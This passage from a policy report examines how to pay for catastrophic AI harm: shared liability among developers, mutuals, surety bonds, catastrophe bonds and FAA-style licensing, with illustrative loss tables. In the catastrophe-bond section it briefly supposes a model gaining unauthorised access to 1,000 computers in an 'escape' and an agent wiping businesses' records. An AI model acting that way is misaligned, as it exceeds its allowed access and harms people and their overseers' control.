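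*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a design where ordinary insurers would pay first, then the AI industry, and finally the government. CSIS describes the design as about $500 million of private cover for each developer, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call the proportions illustrative.

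The many contributors include employees of AIUC, OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers and brokers, though they may not agree with every claim. Trout and colleagues describe the mutual as a "group captive". Unlike a captive with a single owner, it would put other companies' money at risk. They want conventional insurers to provide expertise but do not expect them to provide most of the money.

If developers refused to form a mutual, a state could set up a joint underwriting association, the shared pool that Trout suggests for risks ordinary insurers won't cover. In a typical association, every company that sells a certain kind of insurance in the state must join as a condition of its licence. If premiums do not cover the claims, the member insurers usually split the loss by market share, so an insurer with 5% of the market would pay $100 million of a $2 billion loss. Several American states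 created these associations in the 1970s, when doctors could not find malpractice insurance.

An association would guarantee that developers could buy a policy, but it would not make them liable for harm caused by other developers. Insurers would bear the loss and might recover some of it by raising prices for other customers. Developers would have no new reason to monitor their rivals, and an insurer forced to take a small share of the risk would have little reason to study it.

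### Dividing a $60 billion loss

Suppose there are five frontier developers, and a model from developer A causes $60 billion of harm. A can pay $20 billion. The table compares a $2 billion compulsory policy, a mutual that has already collected $10 billion, Friedman's rule, and a layered system with a $20 billion pool. In the layered system, all five developers contribute equally to the pool after the accident and owe nothing more, as in the nuclear scheme.

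| Arrangement | Insurers or mutual's fund | Developer A | Other four developers | Unpaid, or left to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory policy | $2 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $38 billion |
| Mutual | $10 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $30 billion |
| Shared residual liability | $0 | $20 billion | $40 billion | $0 |
| Layered system | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | $39.5 billion |

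The layered system would let A pay only $4 billion when it could afford $20 billion. A law could prevent this by making A use up its own assets before the pool paid anything.

Friedman's rule is the only one that covers the whole loss, provided the other four developers can pay $40 billion. Whether they can depends on how the law divides that sum among them. The next table gives amounts in billions of dollars and assumes a regulator has given each developer a risk score.

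| Developer | Revenue | Can pay | Risk score | Equal share | Share by revenue | Share by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 40 | 10 | 3.2 | 16 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 4 |

Only the split by revenue raises the full amount. If the developers split the bill equally, E would owe more than three times what it has, leaving victims $7 billion short. If they split it by risk, D and E would both go bankrupt and victims would be $5 billion short.

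The split also affects who has a reason to watch A. Suppose a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of this disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. A would save $20 million a year on average (0.001 × $20 billion), so it would not take the precaution unless its rivals paid the other $30 million a year.

Under the revenue split, the precaution would save B $24 million a year and C $12 million, so the two could cover its $30 million cost between them. E would save less than $1 million and would have little reason to contribute. Under the equal split, B, C and D would each save $10 million, so each would have to contribute its full saving. Under the risk split, all three would again have to contribute. Sharing liability gives developers a reason to pay for safety, but someone still has to organise the payment and stop developers from leaving the cost to their rivals.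 A mutual could do this by making the precaution a condition of cover.

A different weakness of the revenue split is that developers can't reduce their share by being careful, as they can under the risk split. If D halved its risk score from 40 to 20, its share of the $40 billion would fall from $16 billion to $10 billion. But the others would have to make up the difference, and B's share would rise from $8 billion to $10 billion. B would therefore gain by exposing D's bad practices and could lose by helping D to improve.

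This works against Friedman's hope that developers would share their safety tools. B might still want to help D, because a safer D would be less likely to cause a disaster that B had to pay for. A mutual could avoid the conflict by charging each member a fixed premium per point of risk, so that lowering one member's premium would not raise another's.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* compares AI with early nuclear power because people saw both as profitable, unpredictable and capable of devastating harm. Trout also stresses how large and uncertain the risks of both technologies are. This similarity supports arranging insurance before a disaster happens, but whether developers could insure one another depends more on what kind of industry they form.

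The nuclear scheme spreads its $15 billion second layer over 95 reactors. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so an AI pool would rely heavily on those three, and one of them might well have caused the disaster the pool has to pay for.

Nuclear engineers can judge another company's plant because reactors have much in common. Many utilities also serve separate regions, so they lose little by helping each other. But AI developers compete directly, and an engineer who examined a rival's unreleased model could learn valuable secrets. A mutual for AI developers would therefore probably have to employ its own inspectors.

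Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients and could buy insurance elsewhere. This is good evidence that rivals can share losses, but weaker evidence that they could inspect each other's most valuable technology.

A nuclear accident happens at a known site and usually does most of its direct damage in the surrounding region, but a fault in a widely used AI model can lead to thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but cannot price a failure that leads to so many simultaneous claims (discussed in *The coverage gap*).

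A single flaw may also cause failures at several developers. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, lists cloud regions, chip drivers and software libraries among the components AI companies share. If a flaw in one of them caused disasters at A, B and C at the same time, only D and E, with $15 billion between them, would be left to help pay.

Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence, so the government can require its owner to join the scheme. It may not be able to require the same of every AI developer, because anyone can run a model once its weights are published, even if the developer is in another country or no longer exists. State guaranty associations generally cover only insurers licensed in the state. An AI pool with a similar limit would pay nothing to people harmed by a non-member's model. Without that limit, members would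 be guaranteeing a developer they had no power to inspect.

The nuclear approach therefore works best when a disaster has one identifiable cause at one member, such as a failed test or the theft of a model. It works poorly when the cause is a flaw that several members share or a model that nobody controls any longer.

### Paying for a reckless member

Careful developers might object to paying for a reckless one. The research memo gives the example of two AI companies that an insurer places in the same risk tier, although only one tests its models rigorously. They pay about the same premium, so the safer company subsidises the other.

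Friedman proposes charging riskier developers more. But compute, parameter count and revenue mostly measure a developer's size. If D doubled its safety testing, none of these would change, and D would still owe the same share. A fair formula would need evidence about security, test results and past incidents. A mutual that reviewed its members could gather this evidence, but basic shared liability gives nobody the right to demand it.

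Friedman also argues that the present system already encourages recklessness, because victims bear any loss that a developer cannot pay. If rivals had to pay instead, the loss would fall on companies that understand the technology and have a reason to object. This is a persuasive answer to the complaint about fairness, since careful developers can do more to prevent the disaster than strangers can. But careful developers still need some power over the reckless company, because B cannot order A to stop even if it suspects that A's tests are unsafe.

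Treating payments as loans would make the reckless developer bear more of the cost, but only if it survived. Suppose the law let A keep half of its $20 billion to continue operating. The other developers would then have to lend $50 billion, which A would need ten years to repay at $5 billion a year, without interest. If A had to spend everything it had first, it would probably have no business left to generate the money for repayment.

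### Collusion and exclusion

Developers who meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices or keep out a new competitor. American courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test, but suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove any doubt.

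Some developers may want to agree on limits to AI development as well as on safety tests. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that AI companies agree to limits on developing increasingly powerful models. Such a limit could prevent a disaster, but it could also protect the companies already in the lead. A narrow antitrust exemption could allow shared incident reports and security standards but not price agreements, and a public regulator could decide whether to approve any limit on training.

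A mutual would have even more power if insurance were compulsory and nobody else sold it. Its members could then shut down a competitor by refusing to cover it. To restrain a monopoly insurer, Trout suggests either regulating premiums or encouraging a mutual, but a mutual run by a few established companies would need restraint too. The law could set public conditions for membership and let rejected applicants appeal. A joint underwriting association could also insure developers that the mutual turned away.

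Members might also be too lenient with one another. Trout and colleagues expect a mutual to be independent enough of any one member to act as a real check on it. Independence is harder to achieve with five members than with dozens of utilities, especially if votes are proportional to premiums and premiums to revenue. B might then control much of the mutual meant to supervise it. Independent directors and equal votes would reduce this problem, but B might refuse to join if it had to provide most of the money without most of the control.

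### One disaster could hit every member

The split of A's $40 billion shortfall assumed that the other developers kept all their assets, but a disaster large enough to bankrupt A might also frighten the other developers' customers and investors. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe could make investors pull out suddenly and set back adoption of the technology by a decade.

Suppose the disaster halves what each surviving developer can pay. D would have $6 billion and E $1.5 billion. Under the risk split, they would leave $12.5 billion of their shares unpaid, up from $5 billion. If B and C had to cover this gap in proportion to their revenue, C would owe about $16 billion of its remaining $20 billion, so each bankruptcy would make the next more likely.

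A cap on each member's payment would stop this chain. With a cap of $5 billion, B, C and D would survive, but E would still fail and the four would raise only $16.5 billion of the $40 billion. Yearly instalments, which the nuclear scheme uses, would also protect members but make victims wait. Trout and colleagues treat losses above roughly $50 billion as too large for private markets, so the government would bear most of the $60 billion in this example.

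Money collected before a disaster would be safer than a promise to pay afterwards. A mutual that kept its fund in government bonds could still pay claims if its members' shares collapsed. But the fund might take years to grow large enough, while its members continued to train more powerful models.

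## Surety bonds, catastrophe bonds and set-aside funds

A developer could pay someone outside the industry to commit the money in advance, instead of relying on its rivals. Surety companies do this for duties whose cost is known, and investors in catastrophe bonds might do it for AI disasters. A developer could also set money aside itself, as nuclear plant owners do to dismantle their reactors.

### How a surety bond works

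A surety bond involves a firm, a guarantor and a public body. Suppose a mining company must restore its land when it stops digging, and the regulator puts the cost at $100 million. The company pays the guarantor, called a surety, a fee of perhaps $2 million a year. If the company does not restore the land, the surety must pay the regulator $100 million, or do the work itself if the regulator agrees. The surety then has a legal right to recover its money from the company. The surety often asks for collateral at the start, such as cash or a bank's promise to pay, in case the company has no money left to recover.

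Because the surety can recover what it pays from the company, a surety bond preserves the company's incentive to restore the land, which insurance weakens. Suppose the company could restore the land for $60 million by doing the work as it goes. If an insurer would pay for the restoration, the company saves $60 million by doing nothing. Under a surety bond, the company would owe the surety $100 million if it did nothing, so it restores the land itself.

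If the company goes bankrupt after giving the surety $30 million in collateral, and has no other assets, the surety loses $70 million. A surety may therefore ask a financially weak firm for more collateral or turn it away.

A regulator can set the size of a mining bond because it knows roughly what restoration involves. West Virginia, for instance, requires at least 500 woody plants per acre on land that will become forest. Nobody can specify in advance what repairing the damage from an AI catastrophe would involve. A surety asked to guarantee $500 billion for a developer with $50 billion would know that, if it paid the full claim, it could not recover most of the money from the developer. It would refuse or demand collateral for nearly the whole sum, which would make the bond a capital requirement with an added fee.

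Some smaller duties would suit a bond better. If a frontier developer went bankrupt, someone would have to guard its model weights, shut down its agents in an orderly way and preserve its records for investigators. A regulator could estimate what a year of this work would cost and require a bond for that amount.

### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

American coal companies must restore the land they mine and guarantee the cost before they start. According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, regulators held about $10.2 billion in these guarantees in 2017. Surety bonds made up $7.8 billion, and collateral such as cash and letters of credit made up another $1.2 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion was in self-bonds, in which a company merely promises to pay from its own resources.

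Self-bonding was open only to companies with a record of solvency. They also had to pass a financial test, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million, and their self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of their tangible net worth in the United States. Regulators struggled to apply these rules because the accounts they received showed companies' past finances, and a financially healthy subsidiary could have a parent company in financial trouble. A state might not know how much a company had already promised to cover in other states.

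In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt while holding about $2 billion in self-bonds. Wyoming had ordered one of them to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid guarantee because a working mine seemed more likely than a closed one to pay for restoration. In exchange, Wyoming received a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, if the company was liquidated.

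The operator replaced its self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. By late 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so taxpayers narrowly avoided a $2 billion loss. This depended on the companies still being able to reorganise and find new guarantors, which would be much harder for a developer bankrupted by a disaster it caused.

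US self-bonds fell from $3.86 billion in mid-2016 to nearly $1 billion, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing them. The federal Bureau of Land Management had already abolished them for metal mines in 2001, reasoning that any company sound enough to guarantee itself should easily find another guarantor. The same reasoning would apply to a rich AI developer that wanted to pledge its own balance sheet, at least for sums that a surety or bank could provide.

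Third-party guarantees did not always cover the full costs either. Operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding schemes that pool operators' money, the amount was enough in 52% of cases and too small in 22%, and regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest.

One cause of the shortfalls was water pollution that nobody had allowed for. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to pollute water for the long term, so the original guarantee includes nothing for treating it. By the time the pollution appears, the operator may not have the money to increase the guarantee. An AI regulator could make the same mistake. It would not license a model that it expected to cause a catastrophe, so it might not require the developer to provide any money to cover one.

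These figures show only whether the money was available. Economists have studied oil and gas drillers in Texas to see whether bonds also make companies more careful.

### Saving up to dismantle a reactor

The owner of an American nuclear plant must show that it can pay to dismantle the plant and clean up the site. Owners usually build up a trust fund while the plant is earning money. The trust keeps the money outside the company's control, so a struggling owner can't spend it on something else.

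Suppose dismantling a reactor will cost $1 billion in today's money, and the fund earns 2% a year above inflation. The owner can reach the target by paying in about $16.6 million a year for 40 years. If the plant closes after 20 years, the fund will hold only about $400 million.

Investment returns alone, however, would fill the gap in about 46 more years, which is soon enough for a closed reactor because US rules generally allow 60 years for decommissioning. Victims of an AI disaster would need compensation much sooner. The risk also begins the day a developer first runs a dangerous model, when the fund would be almost empty.

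Like a surety bond, a set-aside fund suits only costs of known size, such as the cost of closing a laboratory safely. A developer could combine the two by first posting a bond for the full cost, then reducing the bond as the fund grows.

### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

In January 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI in an essay for AI Frontiers. Investors in such a bond lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in a market that would need such measurements. Weil is the law professor who also argues for compulsory insurance.

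Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. It issues the bond through a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that exists only to hold the money and make the payments. Investors pay in $100 million, which the special-purpose company keeps in safe assets such as government bonds. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. A 12% coupon would be $12 million a year.

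If the bond's term ends without a disaster, the investors get their $100 million back. If a disaster meets the conditions written into the bond, known as the trigger, the special-purpose company releases some or all of the money to pay for the harm. The money is available even if the disaster bankrupts the developer and its rivals, which is the main advantage over shared liability.

Unlike a surety, the investors can't recover their loss from the developer. The bond therefore creates the same moral hazard as insurance, and the proposal relies on the coupon to counter it.

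### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil calculate the coupon from the share of their money that investors expect to lose in an average year, L, and a risk multiple, m:

coupon = L + m × L.

They assume an expected loss of 2% and a risk premium of 4 to 6 times that, since investors charge more for risks that are new or hard to model. The coupon is then between 10% (2% + 4 × 2%) and 14% (2% + 6 × 2%). They guess that five large developers might each pay $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. Dividing that total by 14% and by 10% gives a range of about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

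Investors would expect to lose only $7–10 million a year in return for that $50 million. The rest would mostly compensate them for taking a risk they cannot measure well. Traders usually define the multiple as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss. On that definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 gives a coupon of 8–12%, and the same payments support about $420–625 million.

The expected loss matters more than the definition, and little evidence supports the 2% estimate. If investors expected to lose 5% a year and wanted the same multiples of expected loss, the coupon would be 25–35%, and $50 million would pay a year's coupon on only $143–200 million of bonds.

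Also, the whole total would be available for a single disaster only if the developers shared one bond. If each had its own, its $10 million a year would buy just $70–100 million of cover. With a joint bond, careful developers would help to pay for cover that a reckless one might use up.

Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same coupons, a market that size would cost the industry $300–700 million a year, or $60–140 million for each of five developers. A developer with $60 billion in revenue could easily afford $140 million, but that would be 7% of revenue for a developer with $2 billion.

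### Three triggers and one blackout

Suppose the five developers have issued a joint bond of $400 million. Criminals use an agent built on developer A's model to break into a regional power grid. Four million customers lose power for two days, at a cost of $3 billion. Insurance covers only $600 million of this, because many policies exclude AI or cyberattacks.

Under the first kind of trigger, the bond pays when a court awards damages against A. This ties the payment closely to legal responsibility, but A would argue that the criminals caused the blackout, and the case could take years. If A settled out of court, the trigger might never be met. The bond would also need a rule for holding investors' money past the end of its term, since a three-year bond might otherwise repay them before the verdict.

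The bond could pay out much sooner if payment depended on a measured event, such as an AI agent cutting power to at least three million customers for 24 hours. The grid operator could confirm the size of the blackout within days, but investigators would still have to trace the attack to an agent. Payment could instead depend on something easier to detect, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to 1,000 computers. The bond might then pay out for an escape that did no harm, and pay nothing for the blackout if the agent had needed only a few computers to cause it.

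The third option is to base payment on the total losses that AI causes across the industry. Suppose the bond pays when these losses pass $1 billion in a year. The blackout meets this condition if the total includes all $3 billion of harm, but not if it includes only insured losses. This matters because existing loss indices often count what insurers pay. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) reports that one loss-estimating firm calls an event a cyber catastrophe when insured losses exceed $250 million. An industry total avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, though someone must still decide which losses AI caused. It also weakens each developer's reason to be careful, as Reti and Weil acknowledge.

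They suggest combining triggers. In this example, confirmation of the blackout would freeze the $400 million, and a court ruling against A would release it. This protects the money during the litigation, but victims still have to wait. A better version might pay a small part immediately for emergency needs, as nuclear insurers did for families after Three Mile Island.

It is still unsettled what counts as an AI disaster. One reader of the AI Frontiers essay asked what would happen if a human willingly helped the AI, or if systems from several developers acted together. The bond terms would need to cover such cases before the bonds are sold, because investors and victims would have opposite interests afterwards.

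Most existing catastrophe bonds avoid the problem by paying according to the claims that an insurer has to meet. According to the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, a trade publication, 81% of the money raised that quarter used this kind of trigger, while 15% used industry losses and just over 3% used measured events. An AI developer has no policyholders whose claims could trigger a bond, but the developers' mutual would. If the mutual issued the bond, it could pay out once claims on the mutual passed an agreed sum.

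### Who would build the safety index

Under Reti and Weil's plan, the coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge that varied with a "Catastrophic Risk Index" of each developer's safety practices. A $600 million bond for North Carolina's property insurers, sold in February 2025, is a partial precedent. The risk managers' association GARP (2025) describes it as the first catastrophe bond to reward measures taken before a disaster to reduce damage, after several failed attempts. However, researchers still disagree about which AI safeguards work, whereas builders know a good deal about making a house withstand a storm.

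The surcharge would also be small unless the bonds were large. Suppose the safest developer pays a coupon of 10% and the most dangerous pays 14%. The difference on a $100 million bond is $4 million a year. For the saving to cover the precaution in the earlier example, which cost $200 million a year, a developer moving from the worst score to the best would need a $5 billion bond, as much as Reti and Weil expect the whole industry to have within years.

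The index might do more good through disclosure. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and admit outside auditors before investors would buy. Bad results could then influence regulators and customers, even if they added little to the coupon.

Reti and Weil expect an industry consortium or a standards body to build the index from the work of testing organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A consortium of developers would be a poor choice, since its members would set the scores that determine their own payments. Weil raises a similar objection to verifiers paid by developers. An independent body could assign auditors in rotation and pay them from a levy on every bond. Investors would also be a check, because they could refuse to buy if they thought the scores too generous.

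### Investors who already own technology shares

Hurricanes have little effect on most share prices, so a hurricane bond lets investors earn a return that doesn't depend on the stock market. An AI disaster that wiped out an AI catastrophe bond would probably also push down AI companies' share prices. Investors who already own many technology shares would want a higher coupon to take on the risk of both losses at once.

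Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares while collecting the coupon. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into an AI bond at 12% and expects a disaster to cut technology shares by 20%. To make $10 million from that fall, the investor would have to bet $50 million against the shares. But in a year without a disaster, a 2.4% rise in the shares would cost the investor $1.2 million, the whole coupon. Options that pay only after a steep fall would limit this loss, but their price would also come out of the coupon.

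The hedge therefore appeals more to funds that already expect technology shares to fall than to ordinary catastrophe bond investors. Pain found investors cautious about cyber bonds for a similar reason, since one attack could hit many companies and lower the prices of many assets at once.

### How large the market is

Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, and bond sales for the year had reached $22 billion. Reti and Weil's first $350–500 million would be less than 1% of the outstanding total and about the size of two average deals from the second quarter, when the average was $236 million. Conditions also favour issuers because the multiples of expected loss that investors demand have been falling, according to AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers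 Compress* (2026).

Cyber bonds are a better guide to how investors would treat AI. The insurer Beazley issued the first ones in 2023, in three private deals totaling $81.5 million, according to Artemis' *“Pleasing” to see cyber catastrophe bond market develop*. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research group, lists larger deals that followed that year, including $75 million for AXIS and $150 million for Chubb. By December 2024 the total had reached $800 million, less than 1.7% of the catastrophe bond market, and investors were demanding higher returns than they did for natural disasters. Experienced insurers sponsored these bonds and could use real claims to set the trigger, advantages the first AI bonds would lack.

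The cyber bond market then stalled. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported in September that nobody had sold a cyber bond in 2026 in the main format for institutional investors. Beazley returned in late November, seeking to raise at least $200 million with a new cyber bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

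The market for cyber catastrophe bonds is small because ordinary reinsurance is readily available, not because investors have lost confidence, according to the rating agency S&P (Willard, 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*). AI developers have no such cheap alternative for catastrophes, so a law that required cover could create more demand for AI bonds than insurers have shown for cyber bonds.

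Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also decline because the trigger was vague or they already owned too many technology shares. A regulator would have to ask investors why they declined before treating a failed sale as evidence about the models.

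## Writing the requirement into a licence

A law that accepts insurance policies, bonds or funds as proof of ability to pay must also specify how much a developer needs, who checks it and what happens when it runs out. These terms fit naturally in a licence, which the government can refuse or withdraw. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already licenses American commercial rocket launches this way. It calculates how much harm each launch could plausibly do to outsiders, and the company must show that it can pay that much before it launches.

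### How the FAA sets the sum for a launch

The federal regulation *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (eCFR) calls the sum the "maximum probable loss". For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening on that launch. For government property and for government staff involved in the launch, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, which leaves out more of the rare accidents.

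The FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by an advisory committee dominated by the space and insurance industries, describes the method. Analysts simulate many possible accidents, varying how the rocket fails and where the debris lands. For each accident, they estimate how many people it would kill or seriously injure, count each casualty as a $3 million loss, and add the cost of repairing damaged buildings. They then find the loss that matches the threshold.

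Suppose the simulations for one launch produce these results, with no damage to buildings:

| Public casualties | Chance of at least this many | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1 million | $15 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90 million |
| 200 | 1 in 200 million | $600 million |

The maximum probable loss is $90 million. The company does not have to insure against the accident with 200 casualties, because it is too unlikely to count. Real maximum probable losses are often around $100 million, according to the committee.

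The requirement to cover harm to the public cannot exceed $500 million or the most coverage that insurers worldwide will sell at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. The limit for damage to government property is $100 million.

The FAA based its threshold of 1 in 10 million on its view of what Congress wanted, not on accident data. In 1996 it explained that a launch from a federal site should have no more than about a 1 in 1 million chance of injuring a member of the public. If it had used that figure as the threshold, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and nobody would have needed insurance, which the agency did not think Congress wanted.

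The committee wants to move the threshold to 1 in 1 million, which would cut the requirement in the example from $90 million to $15 million. It also wants to keep the value of $3 million per casualty, which has not changed since 1986. It cites a government figure of $7.5 million for a life in 2020, which would instead raise the $90 million requirement to $225 million. Both recommendations would save launch companies money. The main evidence for them is that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public. That is a good record, but 1,000 launches are far too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1 million from one of 1 in 10 million.

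The government may pay claims above the company's cover, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* allows this only if Congress provides the money, and excludes harm that the company caused by wilful misconduct. The commitment was due to exclude lic applications made after September 2025, but SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the annual defence bill would extend the deadline to September 2028.

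The government has a special reason to share this risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that two treaties make the United States liable for damage its launches do to other countries. No similar treaty covers AI, so Congress would need another reason to give developers the same help.

### What an AI agency would need

An AI agency would need a counterpart for each input to the FAA's calculation:

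| What the FAA uses | What an AI agency would need |
|---|---|
| Ways a rocket could fail, with probabilities | Ways a model could cause harm, with probabilities based on tests and past incidents |
| Locations of people and buildings | Hospitals, power grids and other systems that the model runs or could reach |
| Physical models of falling debris | Models of how far an attack or fault would spread before someone stopped it |
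| $3 million per casualty, plus repair costs | Values for deaths, injuries, lost data and hours of disruption |
| A threshold of 1 in 10 million | A threshold suited to much less certain estimates |

The FAA can set insurance requirements without a record of public casualties because engineers understand how rockets break up and where the pieces fall. An AI agency would have neither a long loss record nor a comparable science of how models cause harm, so it would have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

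Small changes in that judgement could then have enormous effects. Suppose experts make these estimates for one developer:

| Harm to third parties | Chance in a year of at least this much |
|---|---|
| $300 million | 1 in 20 |
| $4 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $500 billion | 1 in 500 |

The developer would need $4 billion with a threshold of 1 in 100 and $500 billion with a threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the experts then decided that the chance of the worst disaster was 1 in 1,500 rather than 1 in 500, the requirement would fall back to $4 billion, even though nobody can estimate the risks of AI that finely. The FAA's own threshold would include almost any disaster an expert could describe, because no test could show that its probability was below 1 in 10 million.

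A ceiling of $500 million would make the requirement stable, but only because most of the calculation would no longer affect it. This developer would need $500 million under any of these thresholds, a thousandth of the harm in the worst case.

The FAA chose its threshold partly for the requirement it would produce, so an AI agency might do better to choose the required amount first. It could aim for the amount that makes an important precaution worthwhile ($200 billion in the earlier example), or for the most that insurers, investors and other developers could supply together. Scenarios would still help it decide which developers need more cover than others.

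The agency must also decide what counts as one activity. A launch has a beginning and an end, and the FAA sets separate sums for the preparations and the flight. An AI agency could set one sum for training and internal tests, another for running a model as a service, and a third for publishing its weights. The first sum would cover a dangerous model before it had any customers.

A launch company must give the FAA the information it needs and promptly report changes. The FAA then has 90 days to calculate the sum and can revise it until the activity ends. An AI agency would need similar powers, including access to unreleased models and their test results. It would also need experts. The FAA's space office had 158 staff in August 2024, about two-thirds of whom worked on licensing, and launch companies still complained of delays.

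Launch companies also complain that the FAA would not give the committee full access to its contractor's reports. They argue that a company could choose a safer site or design if it knew which risks were raising its requirement. An AI developer would also want to see the calculation, but it might include details of how to attack a power grid, which could help criminals. The agency could give each developer its own results in confidence and publish only the general method.

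### Who must comply, and for which harms

The Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability has the most detailed definitions for AI. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would apply to developers of general-purpose models that used more than 10²⁶ training operations and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. A licence could start from this definition, but a developer might not know whether its model is that powerful until it has trained and tested it, and by then it should already have cover. The licence would therefore have to apply to any planned training run above the compute threshold.

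Several companies may contribute to one accident, for example if one trains a model and another retrains it. The bill would make all the frontier developers involved jointly liable, so victims could collect the whole sum from any of them. It would exempt businesses that use the model and cancel contracts that pass the developer's liability on to those businesses. Space launch rules avoid some disputes between companies by requiring the licensee's policy to cover its customers and suppliers. These companies also agree not to sue one another over damage to their own property, which leaves more of the insurance for outsiders.

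A launch policy covers bodily injury, including mental injury, and damage to physical property. That coverage suits falling debris but would miss many of the losses an AI model could cause. Suppose an AI agent wipes the records of 1,000 businesses, and each loses $2 million while it is closed. Their buildings and machines still work, so a policy with the same coverage might pay nothing towards the $2 billion loss. An AI licence would have to name lost data and business interruption as losses the insurance must cover.

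The model bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over 12 months. These thresholds decide when strict liability applies. The required insurance should also cover harm below them, because an accident that killed 99 people could still lead to large claims under ordinary negligence law.

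Exclusions need equal care. If launch insurers usually exclude a risk, and cover is not available at a reasonable price, the government can pay those claims from the first dollar. The FAA committee wants the agency to confirm that this applies to nuclear material on spacecraft, which launch insurers will not cover. If an AI law copied this rule, insurers could exclude biological weapons or attacks on power grids and leave taxpayers to pay for the harms that most worry supporters of compulsory insurance. Trout's narrow mandate would forbid such exclusions.

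### Proof that the money exists

A launch company must normally send the FAA a certificate signed by the insurer at least 30 days before launch. A broker must also confirm that the policy meets the rules. Companies can offer other kinds of proof, but must submit them 60 days ahead and explain how they would pay claims. Some deposit the full amount of the maximum probable loss in an account.

The committee wants the rules to list letters of credit, parent guarantees, surety bonds and a "financial self-test" as acceptable proof. The first three bring in someone else's money, while a self-test only shows that the company looks able to pay. Coal companies qualified for self-bonds this way and held about $2 billion of them when they went bankrupt. An AI licence should exclude self-tests, along with pure captive insurers, which put no outsider's money at risk.

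The committee would also abolish the broker's letter and stop the FAA from judging insurers' reputations, arguing that insurance regulators already supervise insurers. This argument is reasonable for a $100 million launch policy, but an AI insurer might promise $2 billion to each of several developers, and one shared flaw could trigger all the claims at once. The AI agency should therefore check that the insurer could pay them all together.

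Launch rules also specify what the policy must contain. The insurer must pay from the first dollar of loss. The company can agree to a deductible only if it sets that money aside, for example in an escrow account held by a third party. The insurer must still pay if the company goes bankrupt or fails to pay its premium.

If the company breaks the policy's conditions, however, it can lose its own protection, although its customers and suppliers keep theirs. This gap would matter more for AI, because insurers would probably want a developer's policy to depend on many safety conditions. An AI law could close the gap by making the insurer pay victims first and then letting it recover the money from the developer. Launch insurers normally have to give up this right of recovery, so the law could not copy their terms unchanged.

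Under the launch rules, victims have to claim from the company, and its insurer pays what the company owes. The rules give them no right to claim directly from the insurer. Bankruptcy would complicate this, because American law normally halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company. A large AI disaster could easily bankrupt the developer, so the law should let victims sue the insurer directly, up to the policy limit. They would still have to prove that the developer was liable.

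### Cancellation and lapse

Nobody can cancel or reduce a launch company's required insurance without giving the FAA 30 days' notice and getting its approval. This prevents an insurer from withdrawing just before a dangerous launch. Launch insurance often ends about 30 days after the flight, so the insurer is rarely committed for long.

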